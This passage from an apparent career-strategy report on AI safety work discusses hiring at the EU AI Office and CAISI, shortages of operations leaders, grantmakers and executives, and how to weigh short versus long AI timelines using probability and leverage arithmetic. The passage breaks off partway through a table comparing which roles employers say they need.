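A Commission official said in Dagens PS's August article *EU blir världens AI-polis* (in Swedish) that the office has about 145 staff. One researcher estimated that only about 35 of them work on the most powerful models and that the job will probably take more than 150. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people. Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported at the end of July that the office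 was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If all 38 are new, the number of people doing this work would roughly double, but the three figures are so close that the articles may be describing much the same team.

*EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026) reports that eight think tanks have asked the Commission to increase its enforcement staff from 36 to 160 by 2030. That would mean adding about 29 people a year through the end of 2030. If 15% of the staff also left each year, a rate assumed here for illustration, the Commission would have to hire about 44 people a year. But the request comes from outside organizations that want stronger enforcement, so a student in Brussels should not count on 124 new jobs.

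Dagens PS reports that recruitment is slow, largely because the EU's rigid pay scale compares badly with AI company salaries. This gives an advantage to Europeans who understand AI and would accept the lower pay. The office can also get advice without hiring, from a new panel of 60 independent experts described in Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. These experts could help judge whether a test was good, but they probably can't replace staff who run investigations every day.

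When these jobs are filled matters, as well as how many there are. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that signed a letter urging firm enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. If she is right, an official already in place in August 2026 had more influence than an equally good one who joins in 2029. SaferAI wanted early action, so Touzet had a reason to stress those months. But later officials may still handle more dangerous models and more serious violations.

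### Needs set by mandate and budget

A nonprofit that meets an excellent policy analyst may be able to ask a funder for money and create a job for them. A public body usually can't hire the analyst unless its budget already includes an approved post. Its stated hiring needs therefore depend heavily on what lawmakers have told it to do and how many staff they have agreed to fund.

The answer can change a lot with the budget. CAISI, for example, received $10 million in 2026. A House bill would give it $20 million a year, and the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks it will eventually need about $100 million. The staff numbers below assume that CAISI spends 60% of its budget on people who cost $250,000 each.

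| Annual budget | Staff it would pay for |
|---|---|
| $10 million (2026 funding) | 24 |
| $20 million (House bill) | 48 |
| $100 million (Obernolte's estimate) | 240 |

A CAISI manager with 24 posts and two vacancies could truthfully report a need for two people, even if Obernolte said, also truthfully, that the country needs more than two hundred. Job seekers can use the manager's figure to see how many posts they can apply for now. Obernolte's is more relevant to deciding what to study, provided Congress eventually supplies the money.

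When a public body's duties change, the staff it needs can change too. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK's AISI will publish details of new international standards and make its expertise available to other countries. AISI may now need more people who can negotiate with foreign governments, even if its technical work stays the same. The Prime Minister gave AISI these tasks after it briefed him on growing risks, so they partly reflect its own view of the future.

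A legal duty can also create jobs that have little to do with the worst risks. The EU AI Office has to enforce rules on both loss of control and the labeling of chatbots and deepfakes. A lawyer who joins it to help prevent an AI catastrophe could spend years on labeling rules, so it's important to ask which unit has the vacancy.

### Working in public or at a company

AI companies also employ policy staff to write internal rules, handle compliance and deal with governments. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Frazier (2026) and Bharat Chandar argue that too much expertise is moving to these companies. They say friends and colleagues have left prestigious universities, including their own, Stanford and the University of Texas. Company staff can use models months ahead of the public ones, and the median OpenAI researcher's AI agents do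 the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labor. If the people who understand AI best all work for the companies, society may lose the expertise to govern what those companies build.

A former official makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), which calls for the US government to rebuild its expertise. Without it, regulators would have to rely on companies to tell them whether a safety rule is practical. This argument is strongest for public jobs that would otherwise stay empty, and weaker for a university post with fifty good applicants.

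The early access that worries Frazier and Chandar is also the main reason to join a company. Outsiders often see a model late or not at all. In September, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. A policy employee at the company might have been able to argue for sharing it. Companies also make many safety decisions before any regulator hears about them, and those decisions may be worse if nobody involved cares about safety.

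It is uncertain how much policy employees at an AI company can change, since their managers want the company to succeed. They may help it argue against a law they would have supported as government officials. Some critics say nobody should work at a leading AI company because such companies mainly speed up progress toward dangerous systems. That objection applies more directly to researchers than to policy staff, but a respected policy employee can make a company look more trustworthy than it is.

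Accounting for who would otherwise fill each job probably favors the government one in many cases. Suppose a company policy job can do three times as much good as a government one, but the company's second choice would do it 90% as well. Taking the company job then adds only 0.3 times as much as taking a government post that would otherwise stay empty. If the second choice cared much less about safety and would do only half as much good, the company job would add 1.5 times as much as the government post.

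Someone who hopes to work both at an AI company and in government might do better to start in government if they want a senior role there. Burns lost the top job at CAISI because of his time at Anthropic, but Christiano got a senior technical post there after years at OpenAI. Company experience is probably a greater obstacle to politically visible positions than to technical ones, at least under the current administration.

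## Operations leaders, executives and grantmakers

AI safety nonprofits say they struggle to hire operations leaders and executives, and funders say they struggle to hire grantmakers. Yet some openings for generalists attract hundreds of applicants.

The 80,000 Hours career review *Scaling organisations making AI go well* lists the jobs that employers find hardest to fill: chief operating officers, chiefs of staff, directors of operations, and senior program or people managers. A chief operating officer helps set an organization's strategy and builds the systems to carry it out, including those for hiring and pay. A chief of staff takes work off an executive's hands, for example by running a hiring round. The list comes from two surveys, one by 80,000 Hours and one by an unnamed grantmaker. It is therefore better documented than most claims about these roles, although the review gives no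 counts from either survey.

### Experience and commitment

Employers usually want a senior generalist who has run something before and who also understands and cares about AI safety. Most candidates they meet have either the experience or the understanding and concern, but not both. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes these candidates as "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors" and presents this as anecdotal.

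Even if the description is only roughly right, it explains how a post can attract many applicants and still stay open. Suppose 300 people apply to be head of operations. A tenth have run operations at a growing organization, and a tenth know AI safety well. If the two were unrelated, about three applicants would have both. The real number would probably be lower, because people who have spent ten years managing companies usually haven't been learning about AI safety during that time.

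80,000 Hours says knowledge of the field matters partly because senior staff sometimes have to make decisions in their leaders' place. An organization whose leaders think humanity could go extinct within ten years may budget and take risks very differently from an ordinary charity. 80,000 Hours adds that people do better work when they believe in the mission, and that busy staff are reluctant to train newcomers.

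These reasons apply much more to a chief of staff than to an accountant. Organizations can typically hire finance and legal staff from outside the field, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, and 80,000 Hours says the bar is usually lower for well-defined jobs such as building IT systems.

Experienced professionals from outside the field who want the less well-defined jobs have to show good judgment about AI safety strategy before they have had a chance to practice it. They also have less time than students for courses and conferences. Several hiring managers told 80,000 Hours that it is easier to advance candidates who have written about AI safety online. They also said that short contracts are an underused way for employers and candidates to try each other out.

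Many employers fill senior roles by promoting junior staff. One expert told 80,000 Hours they would accept several fewer years of management experience in a candidate who could stand in for the organization's leaders, for instance by designing a budget around short AI timelines. A junior operations job may therefore lead to a senior one faster than the advertised requirements suggest.

### Do employers look in the right places?

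Critics reply that the field prefers insiders. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* says that almost no pools of experienced fieldbuilders (people who recruit, train and connect others) exist outside the AI safety community. When a commenter doubted this, the author answered that such people exist but are hard to find, because no community brings them together and their job titles rarely include "fieldbuilding." Another commenter still found the claim astounding, since environmental, labor and religious movements have employed organizers for decades. This commenter suggested that the field might be happy with the people it already has.

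An employer who decided to look for union organizers could surely find some, even if unhelpful job titles make a keyword search fail. A better argument for hiring from within the field is that even junior fieldbuilders need to know its organizations and arguments well. The main disagreement is over how long an experienced organizer would take to learn them, and employers don't seem to have published any comparison of inside and outside hires.

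Employers often find senior candidates through referrals and conferences, which favors insiders whether or not they are better candidates. Some outsiders are still hired. In June 2026, the Center for AI Safety (2026) appointed Phil Lau, a former Google executive who had also been chief operating officer of a digital design agency, to run its operations.

Some jobs may also be hard to fill because of how employers define them. BERI, a nonprofit that supports research collaborations, has advertised for a deputy director to do what it says would be five or six jobs at a larger organization, including accounting, cross-border compliance, legal coordination and HR. The deputy is also supposed to run BERI eventually, and the salary is $110,000 to $150,000. Combining the jobs is understandable, since a small organization can't afford six specialists, but few people have done all of them. BERI might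 find candidates more easily if it paid outside firms for the accounting and legal work.

### Why more funding creates more posts

Some philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety in the coming years, and 80,000 Hours expects this to worsen the shortage of managers. Growing organizations need dedicated managers, so an organization may have to hire them before it can use a large grant well.

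80,000 Hours knows of a nonprofit that plans to grow from about 40 to about 80 staff within a year. Kairos, which supports AI safety groups at universities, has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving to cover two years. It doubled in size in six months, plans to double again in the next six, and is hiring for ten roles.

An organization that grows from 40 to 80 people still needs only one chief operating officer. The extra jobs are more likely to be for recruiters, program managers and directors who report to that person. The number of top posts depends mostly on how many organizations exist, so for someone who wants one, new organizations matter more than total funding.

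Lack of interest makes the shortage worse. One expert told 80,000 Hours that good program managers are much harder to find than researchers because fewer candidates want the job. 80,000 Hours also says in its review of fieldbuilding that many qualified people choose direct work instead. Someone who would enjoy running programs may therefore face less competition than an equally able researcher.

### How scarce are grantmakers?

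*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that there are 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers. Hazell, who wrote it just after leaving Coefficient Giving, says he spent 20 minutes on the estimate and has low confidence in it. Including program leaders, advisers and people in similar positions would raise it to perhaps 70 to 90.

Hazell says these grantmakers directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and he expected more than $1 billion in 2026. $1 billion would average $17 million to $33 million per grantmaker on the narrow count, or $11 million to $14 million on the wider one. These are large amounts, but they don't prove that more grantmakers are needed.

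More direct evidence comes from *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026), a post by Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient. He says his organization routinely ends hiring rounds with fewer grantmakers than it planned for, and that when a strong candidate declines an offer, it often hires one fewer grantmaker rather than a slightly weaker one. Few employers say this so plainly, though Muehlhauser was recruiting at the time and had reason to stress the need.

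He expects a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. Without that person, he says, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. The new grantmaker therefore adds value mostly by getting the money spent earlier. If grants made a year later did 80% as much good (an invented figure), granting $30 million one year earlier would be worth about $6 million in additional grants. The benefit would be larger if a project's founders took other jobs while they waited, or if important decisions about AI were made during that year.

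Marcus Abramovitch objected in the comments that the field has about 1,400 workers and 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker. He thought one grantmaker should be able to handle more than that, especially since many grants are renewals and many AI safety workers don't depend on grants. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that much of the job is creating projects that don't exist yet, so the number of people who could work in the field with funding matters more than the number who already do.

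The ratio can't settle the question, for the reason given in the reply. But Abramovitch had a good answer to the reply, which is that if money is plentiful and good projects are scarce, some grantmakers might do more good by starting projects themselves. Hazell also thinks founding and scaling ambitious organizations is probably even more neglected than grantmaking.

The shortage also depends on how thoroughly funders investigate each grant. Another commenter asked why Coefficient didn't lower its standards of rigor instead of hiring. Hazell answered that, as far as he could tell, AI safety funders were already investigating less rigorously than a year earlier. If this continues, the same staff can make more grants, though the grants may be worse.

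80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* says the field will need dozens of new grantmakers and that other major funders also report being short of staff. But Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours and used to employ the review's author. Hazell and Muehlhauser also have close ties to Coefficient, so three of the main public sources on the shortage are closely tied to the same funder.

### Can juniors make grants?

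The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes worked as a temporary grantmaker, said he had stopped urging suitable friends to apply for grantmaking jobs. He had understood from Hazell that these jobs required about six years of experience. If so, he wrote, job advertisements should say so, because otherwise thousands of capable people waste effort on applications.

Muehlhauser disagreed about how much experience grantmakers need. He named four people his team had hired during or soon after their studies, all of whom directed a lot of money within 18 months. Hazell, one of the four, said he had never meant that grantmakers must be senior, only that being bright and young isn't enough. Another commenter pointed out that all four had attended Harvard or Oxford, so other graduates may find their example less encouraging.

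Muehlhauser added that his team can take on only so many juniors before it needs more experienced managers, which is the supervision limit again. So when a hiring round ends with places unfilled, the team may be short of juniors or of managers. If it is short of juniors, a good graduate who joins could give it a grantmaker it would otherwise lack. If it is short of managers, the graduate would more likely take a junior place that somebody else would have filled. Muehlhauser doesn't say which places go unfilled, so a candidate would do well to ask.

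Others question whether juniors make good decisions. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that critics worry policy grantmakers have little direct experience of advocacy. A grantmaker who had also started young defended the practice to the review's author, arguing that advocates rarely learn which of their actions worked, so their experience is worth less than it seems. The review does not compare grants made by junior and senior grantmakers.

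A new funder may be less able to take on beginners. In *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, the OpenAI Foundation sought a mid-career or senior "founding grantmaker" for the program and offered $220,000 to $300,000. The first person in a program has no experienced colleague there to learn from, so this preference doesn't contradict Muehlhauser's experience with a larger team.

### Executives and founders

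The evidence for a shortage of executives is much weaker. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no systematic data, only anecdotes about a few organizations that spent a long time looking for a leader. Part of any shortage may be hidden, because when a leader leaves, a researcher may take over out of duty, and the post then looks filled from outside.

The author also suspects that the field discourages leaders by rewarding researchers more. Directors of most organizations get higher pay and status than their staff, but someone who leads an AI safety organization may get little extra for the added risk and responsibility. This is plausible, but the author gives no salary figures.

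The same review found no solid evidence of a shortage of founders, and no incubator (a program that helps people start organizations) that had published a complaint about one. The author guesses that people start at most a few dozen AI safety organizations a year. There may be enough potential founders but too little support for them, since incubators and funders usually want credibility that people gain through research.

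Muehlhauser is more confident that founders are scarce. He wants dozens of new projects, including a credible scorecard of AI companies, and says that many gaps have attracted no good applications. But he says Coefficient has found successful founders outside its usual networks when its staff had time to search. If so, some of the apparent shortage of founders is due to too few people looking for them.

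### Irving's argument for the unusual post

Someone with the experience to lead might also join an AI company, where many equally senior people already work on safety. Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, told 80,000 Hours that many safety researchers at AI companies should move to governments or nonprofits. He thinks one more researcher adds less at a company because so many already work there, and those who stayed would partly make up for anyone who left. He had made that move himself after leading teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. He wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that he considered coordination important and under-resourced.

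The argument should be stronger for executives, because an organization may have thirty researchers but only one chief executive. But it still depends on who would otherwise do the job. Suppose an additional senior person at a company adds 1 unit of good, after allowing for replacement, and a good executive at a nonprofit produces 5.

| Who would otherwise run the nonprofit | Good added by taking the executive post |
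|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 |
| Someone half as good | 2.5 |
| Someone 80% as good | 1 |
| Someone 95% as good | 0.25 |

On these invented numbers, the executive post is better only if the alternative leader would be less than 80% as good as the candidate. The comparison in the table also depends on the candidate being a good executive. A poor executive could do more harm than a poor senior researcher, who has many colleagues to correct mistakes.

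The situation in the first row is probably rare, because somebody usually covers for a missing leader. In 80,000 Hours' *Expression of Interest* for a chief of staff, for example, an acting director of operations was leading the team while the chief operating officer considered changing roles. A new leader then mainly frees the stand-in to do other work, and adds more if the stand-in was struggling.

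A post may also be vacant for reasons no candidate can fix. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, lost two directors within months, and an excellent replacement might not have lasted any longer.

Irving cofounded the research nonprofit Resolution and is its chief scientist, so he has an interest in persuading people to leave AI companies. He acknowledges that it would probably be bad if all the companies' safety researchers left at once. Before accepting an executive post, a candidate can ask the board who has been doing the work, how long the search has lasted and whom it would appoint if they said no.

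## Choosing which futures to prepare for

A candidate can ask an employer who would do a job if they turned it down, but the value of the job also depends on how AI will develop, which no employer knows. Nobody can prepare equally well for every scenario, so a person has to decide which ones to take most seriously. Many alignment researchers prepare for the scenarios in which they think their work would make the most difference, even if they consider those scenarios unlikely.

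### Why work matters most at even odds

They begin by arguing that one more researcher changes little if the problem is hopelessly hard or if the field will solve it anyway, so an extra person is most likely to matter when success and failure are about equally likely.

The logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that statisticians often use for probabilities, puts numbers on this. Suppose the chance of success, p, depends on the gap between the progress the field makes and the progress it needs:

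p = 1 / (1 + e^−(progress made − progress needed))

A little extra progress then raises p in proportion to p × (1 − p).

| Chance of success without the extra work | p × (1 − p) |
|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 0.01 |
| 5% or 95% | 0.05 |
| 20% or 80% | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 |

The same work raises the chance of success about 25 times as much when that chance starts at 50% as when it starts at 1% or 99%. For example, a project that would raise the chance from 50% to 51% in one scenario would raise it from 99% to only about 99.04% in another.

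People who think AI will probably go well should pay special attention to scenarios that are worse than they expect, while people who think disaster is likely should look at scenarios that are better than they expect, because those are the ones humanity might survive. Preparing for a scenario doesn't require predicting it, so an optimist can spend a career preparing for fast, dangerous progress while expecting progress to be slow and safe.

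People often confuse this reason for assuming the worst with other good ones. A cryptographer, for example, assumes that somebody is reading every message, because a code that stays secure in that case will also work when nobody is listening. That is a sensible way to design a code, but it doesn't help someone decide which future to plan a career around.

The argument also assumes that a person would contribute the same amount of progress in every scenario. This is false for anyone who would still be in training when the important decisions are made. The curve is also a guess, because nobody has measured how the chance of avoiding a catastrophe changes with more researchers. If each unit of progress raised that chance by the same amount, extra work would matter as much at 20% as at 50%. The curve's general shape is plausible, because no amount of work can raise a chance above 100%, but there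 is little reason to trust the exact ratios.

### When the likely future still counts for more

Even if the curve is right, the scenario with the most even odds may not be the one to prepare for, because a person still has to weight each scenario by its probability, as in the formula for the value of a role. Suppose someone believes the following about a slow and a fast scenario, ignoring the remaining 20% probability for simplicity.

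| Scenario | Probability | Chance of success | p × (1 − p) | Probability × p × (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 70% | 95% | 0.0475 | 0.033 |
| Fast | 10% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.025 |

Extra work helps about five times as much in the Fast scenario, but the Slow scenario is seven times as likely, so it contributes more to the expected value of the work. This person would be wrong to dismiss the Slow scenario just because things will probably go well in it.

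But a small change in one estimate would reverse this result. If the chance of success in the Slow scenario were 97% instead of 95%, that scenario's contribution would fall to 0.020, and the Fast scenario would contribute more. Hardly anyone can tell a 95% chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe from a 97% chance. Someone whose choice depends on that difference would do better to look for work that is useful in both scenarios.

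### What a good outcome is worth

So far, success has counted equally in every scenario. In Forethought's January 2026 note on its 2027, 2035 and 2045 scenarios, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill drop this assumption. To value work against AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, they multiply the reduction in risk by how good the future would be without a takeover. Humanity could avoid a takeover and still end up with fewer than twenty people controlling nearly all the world's resources.

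Each of them guessed the chances of avoiding four kinds of failure: extreme concentration of power, other catastrophes such as war or engineered pandemics, too few people in power with good enough values, and a failure to reflect or to reach agreements between people with different values. Multiplying the four chances gives a score for the future.

| Timeline | Taylor's score | MacAskill's score |
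|---|---|---|
| Short (2027) | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| Medium (2035) | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| Long (2045) | 0.14 | 0.043 |

On these scores, a future without a takeover is worth about 30% more on medium timelines than on short ones according to Taylor, and about 50% more according to MacAskill. Short timelines score lower mainly because very fast progress could let a small group seize power. Long timelines score lower mainly because Taylor and MacAskill think China is more likely to be in the lead by then, and that extreme concentration of power is more likely if it is. (Taylor's four chances for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, but this doesn't change the order.)

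Based on these scores, someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point on medium timelines would have to reduce it by more than about 1.5 points on short timelines to have higher leverage there. This comparison leaves out how likely each timeline is. If the person thinks medium timelines are twice as likely as short ones, they would have to reduce the risk by about 3 points on short timelines to justify focusing on them.

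The estimates are too rough to take the 1.5 literally. MacAskill's scores are between a fifth and a third of Taylor's, largely because he is much more pessimistic about the values of the people in power. Both initially thought long timelines would probably have the best futures, and they say redoing the exercise on a different day could easily put short timelines first. They consider the main point conceptual, which seems right. A percentage point of risk may be worth more in one future than in another, and the logistic argument alone does not account for this.

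Forethought gives different advice to workers and funders. It thinks researchers and policymakers who already know the field well and can start immediately would plausibly pass the 1.5-point test, and so should focus on short timelines. It advises funders to focus closer to 2035, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, and later they might also be able to pay for AI researchers as capable as people. Resources would also have time to grow. The effective altruism movement has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year, and eight more years at that rate would make it two to six times as large. Forethought tentatively recommends long timelines for people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, because their work helps only if there is no takeover.

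The note's case for preparing for 2027 applies only to people who can start direct work at once. A newcomer who needs two years of training can't use that advice, because the short timeline will have passed by the time they are ready.

The largest funder, Coefficient Giving, has not followed the advice to funders, at least not with all its money. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says the organization is planning specifically for short timelines, and that Claire Zabel started a team for this last year. It also says that Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. If funders can often move that fast, they have less reason to wait for 2035, although $10 million is tiny compared with the sums Forethought has in mind. A funder can also divide its money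 between timelines, which is harder for a person with one job.

### Which work can wait

Delaney lists further considerations and says it is hard to know how they balance. On short timelines, fewer people will have had the chance to work on AI safety, so each contributes more. Plans made now are also more likely to fit, because today's companies and methods will probably still be the ones that matter. On longer timelines, the field's many junior people will have become more senior, and there is time for things that have to happen in sequence, such as some international agreements.

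Two of his other considerations resemble the logistic argument. If catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of the danger may lie in unusually short timelines, which is a reason to work on those. Long timelines may deserve the work instead if catastrophe is very likely, because most of the chance of avoiding it may lie there. People who agree about when advanced AI will arrive could therefore reasonably choose to work on different timelines because they disagree about how dangerous it will be.

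Delaney also thought the Trump administration's likely resistance to AI safety rules might favor longer timelines. The midterm elections have weakened that point somewhat. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin reports that Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and he thinks Congress could quickly pass measures that both parties already support. But overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so people who work on US policy shouldn't assume a strong AI law will pass in the next two years.

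A common reply is that people should do the work for short timelines first, because only that work is urgent, and switch if progress turns out to be slow. *You should delay engineering heavy research* adds that AI tools are improving so fast that a project begun later may finish sooner, just as a faster spacecraft can overtake one that left years earlier. Its author resolved not to start any bigger project without a clear reason to do it now.

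This argument works for engineering but fails for work that takes many years. Suppose the important decisions come in 2035. A two-year research project can start as late as 2033. But if building a community of AI safety researchers in China takes eight years, somebody has to start by 2027. A person who did two years of urgent work first wouldn't finish until 2037. Forethought gives outreach to students and support for junior politicians as other examples of work whose benefits come slowly.

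The rule also has no end point. In 2029, an AI breakthrough might still be two years away, so the urgent work would come first again, and a field that followed the rule strictly would never begin the slow work. Some people should probably begin it now, and the best candidates may be those who would take too long to prepare for the urgent work anyway.

### The appeal to spend 2027 on AI safety

80,000 Hours has turned the case for short timelines into career advice. In May 2026, a summary by Zershaaneh Qureshi still presented Todd's three timelines, with different career implications for each. Then Luisa Rodriguez, who hosts some of the organization's podcast episodes, asked people to spend 2027 working on AI safety, in an appeal whose written version is dated November 30 (80,000 Hours, *Archive*, 2026). She wants everyone who could make the change, including people who now work on global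 health or factory farming, to plan it that week and apply for several jobs before Christmas.

Rodriguez argues that within 12 to 18 months AI companies could have models that are smarter than people in every way and that nobody can control or switch off. She allows that there may be more time, and addresses people who already think superintelligence might be only a year or two away. Her case therefore depends on a serious chance that 2027 is the last year in which most people's work could make a difference, not on disaster that year being the most likely outcome.

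Forecasters disagree about how large that chance is. In *Paul Christiano*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports that Christiano, a former head of AI safety at the US government's AI institute, sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down. *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* now gives a median of about the end of 2027 for artificial general intelligence, also assuming no deliberate slowdown. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo sees a chance of more than 50% that rapid AI progress will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029, while Ege Erdil puts it at about 20%. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Ryan Greenblatt's estimate, which tlevin used, is that only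 15% of the important decisions fall before 2029. These are individual opinions about different milestones, so averaging them would mean little, but all of them leave room for both very short and much longer timelines.

The appeal's urgency comes from a calculation by Zabel. If only a year remains and switching careers takes three months, nine months are left for useful work, and waiting one month loses more than 10% of that. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on how much time remains.

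| Time until the decisions | Time needed to switch | Useful months | Loss from waiting one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 months | 9 | 11% |
| 1 year | 9 months | 3 | 33% |
| 5 years | 3 months | 57 | 2% |
| 5 years | 9 months | 51 | 2% |

If only a year remains, people who need nine months to switch have the strongest reason to hurry but the least to gain, because they could give up a year of their existing work for three months of AI safety work.

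Three months also seems optimistic for most people, since it has to cover learning the field, finding a job and becoming useful in it. Rodriguez admits that applicants may hear nothing back. Advisers at 80,000 Hours tell her that people drop out reasonably often once they see how much work the change takes. If one person in three (an invented rate) succeeded within three months and the rest never did, trying would yield three useful months on average, not nine.

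Her claim that more applicants would mean more work done is probably the weakest part of the case. She says many organizations can't grow as fast as they need to because they can't find the right people. That is a good reason for an experienced operations manager or security engineer to apply, but a much weaker one for a beginner in research, because limited supervision caps the number of places.

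The work Rodriguez recommends also favors people who can start quickly. Following Zabel, she suggests influencing AI companies, influencing policy that can move fast, or doing safety research that produces useful results soon. Rodriguez discloses that Coefficient Giving, which employs Zabel and helps fund 80,000 Hours, also supports some of the groups she names. These ties don't make the advice wrong, but Zabel's job is to find projects that help on short timelines, so her list wasn't meant to cover longer ones.

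Rodriguez tells people who leave other important work that they can return to it later. Many could, but the work they would have done in 2027 would go undone unless their old employer replaced them. A year's absence could do significant harm at a malaria charity that would struggle to find a replacement.

People can also respond to short timelines without making a full-time switch. Five days before the appeal, Wiblin wrote in 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that most people can't change jobs, and suggested ways to build public pressure, starting with candid conversations with friends and colleagues. Someone who needs two years of training could help build that pressure in 2027 while preparing for a career suited to longer timelines.

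### Can people choose by leverage without fooling themselves?

Leverage is even harder to estimate than probability. Kokotajlo and Erdil's probabilities for the same event differ by a factor of about 2.5. On the logistic curve, extra work has more than eight times as much leverage when the chance of success is 50% as when it is 97%, and two well-informed people could easily disagree by that much. A person who makes rough guesses for ten scenarios and picks the one with the most leverage will also tend to pick one whose leverage they have overestimated.

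Planning by probability alone assumes that a person's work would do as much good in one scenario as in another. That is clearly false for a student who would still be in class during one of them. It is better to estimate the difference and ask how large an error would reverse the choice. Suppose a fast scenario is a quarter as likely as a slow one, and a person thinks their work would do 12 times as much good in it. Preparing for the fast scenario is the better choice unless they have overestimated by a factor of three or more. If their estimate were only 5 times as much, a modest error would reverse the choice, and they should give more weight to the likelier scenario.

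People also risk assuming a convenient world. Someone who fears that alignment is very hard may decide to act as if it were easy, because they think nothing they do will matter otherwise. They may also assume that governments will respond in time and that advanced AI will arrive after they finish their doctorate. Each assumption sounds reasonable, but if they are independent and have chances of 30%, 30% and 50%, the chance that all three are true is only 4.5%. The plan then suits an unlikely future, which the person may have chosen because it fit what they already wanted to do.

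Considering both probability and leverage helps people avoid wishful thinking, provided they write both down. If a future has a 4.5% chance of happening, their work would have to do about 21 times as much good there as it does on average in the other futures for that future to matter as much as all the others combined. Few people would claim that much leverage once they saw the figure. Ignoring leverage wouldn't protect them either, since someone who wants to spend six years on a doctorate can just as easily talk themselves into long timelines.

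The advantage of preparing for a neglected scenario also shrinks as more people do it. Suppose 100 people are preparing for short timelines, and the value of adding one more is inversely proportional to the number already preparing. If that number rises to 400, the next person adds only a quarter as much. Newcomers may well choose the same scenario as each other. *Aspiring AI safety researchers should argmax over AGI* observes that many people entering the field seem to come to believe in short timelines and a high chance of doom. An appeal to thousands of listeners could push them further in the same direction.

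Leverage depends on what other people are doing, so a person should revise their estimate of it as others change their plans. There may still be plenty of room for more people to prepare for short timelines. According to *AI safety landscape and strategic gaps*, much current safety work is most useful if timelines are longer than 15 years. Coefficient's new team and the 80,000 Hours appeal may be changing this, but nobody seems to have counted how many people are preparing for each timeline. Until someone does, candidates can at least ask employers and other applicants which years they are planning for.

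Crowding matters less for work that stays useful on several timelines. Forethought points out that research aimed at short timelines also builds a community that could move on to other problems if AI takes longer. A model evaluator who starts in 2027 would have eight years of experience if AI research weren't fully automated until 2035. Someone who abandoned a degree for a one-year campaign might have gained much less by then.

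## Do the stated needs follow leverage, probability or neither?

Employers may already have weighed different scenarios when deciding whom to hire. If so, a candidate can partly rely on their stated needs instead of estimating everything alone. That depends on whether those needs follow leverage, probability or the employer's present circumstances.

### What each explanation predicts

If employers ask for the people with the most leverage, then when they come to expect advanced AI sooner, they should want more people who can start immediately. They should also sometimes ask for roles that nobody hires for yet, since the most useful work won't always match an existing job.

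If employers plan by probability, their requests should cover the futures they consider likely, including those in which AI progresses slowly. An employer that sees a 60% chance that AI research won't be automated before 2035 should be training some juniors now, because it will probably need experienced staff then.

If stated needs depend on present circumstances, an organization of eight people should want different staff than an organization of twenty does, even if their leaders agree about the future. Stated needs should also change soon after a large grant, a break-in or a new law.

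A finding supports one explanation only if it would be less likely under the others. Suppose a reader starts by considering all three explanations equally likely, then estimates how likely each finding would be under each one (the numbers are invented).

| Finding | If leverage | If probability | If circumstances | Belief in circumstances afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers want people who can start at once | 80% | 60% | 80% | 36% |
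| Organizations start to want managers at about 20 staff | 20% | 20% | 70% | 64% |

The last column is the circumstances figure divided by the sum of all three, such as 0.7 ÷ 1.1. The request for people who can start at once raises the reader's belief in circumstances only from 33% to 36%, although it sounds like a judgement about short timelines. The finding about managers nearly doubles that belief.

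### The roles compared

| Role and finding | Leverage | Probability | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers: employers want people who need little supervision | Fits | Partly fits | Fits |
| Researchers: employers expect to value Connectors more as AI takes over experiments | Partly fits | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| Research managers: organizations start to want them at about 20 staff | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | Fits |
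| Security engineers: AI companies advertise many jobs for them | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Evaluators: METR would like to be many times larger | Fits | Fits | Doesn't fit |
| Policy staff: public bodies ask for the posts that lawmakers fund | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | Fits |
| Mandarin speakers: leaders find them hard to hire | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| European citizens who know AI: leaders find them hard to hire | Partly fits | Partly fits | Fits |

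Six of the eight findings at least partly fit more than one explanation. The other two, on research managers and policy staff, favor circumstances as the explanation.

An employer that expects advanced AI within two years would want researchers who need little supervision, but so would one whose senior staff are too busy to train anyone. The small organizations that told BlueDot they wanted people who can "hit the ground running" could have had either reason or both.

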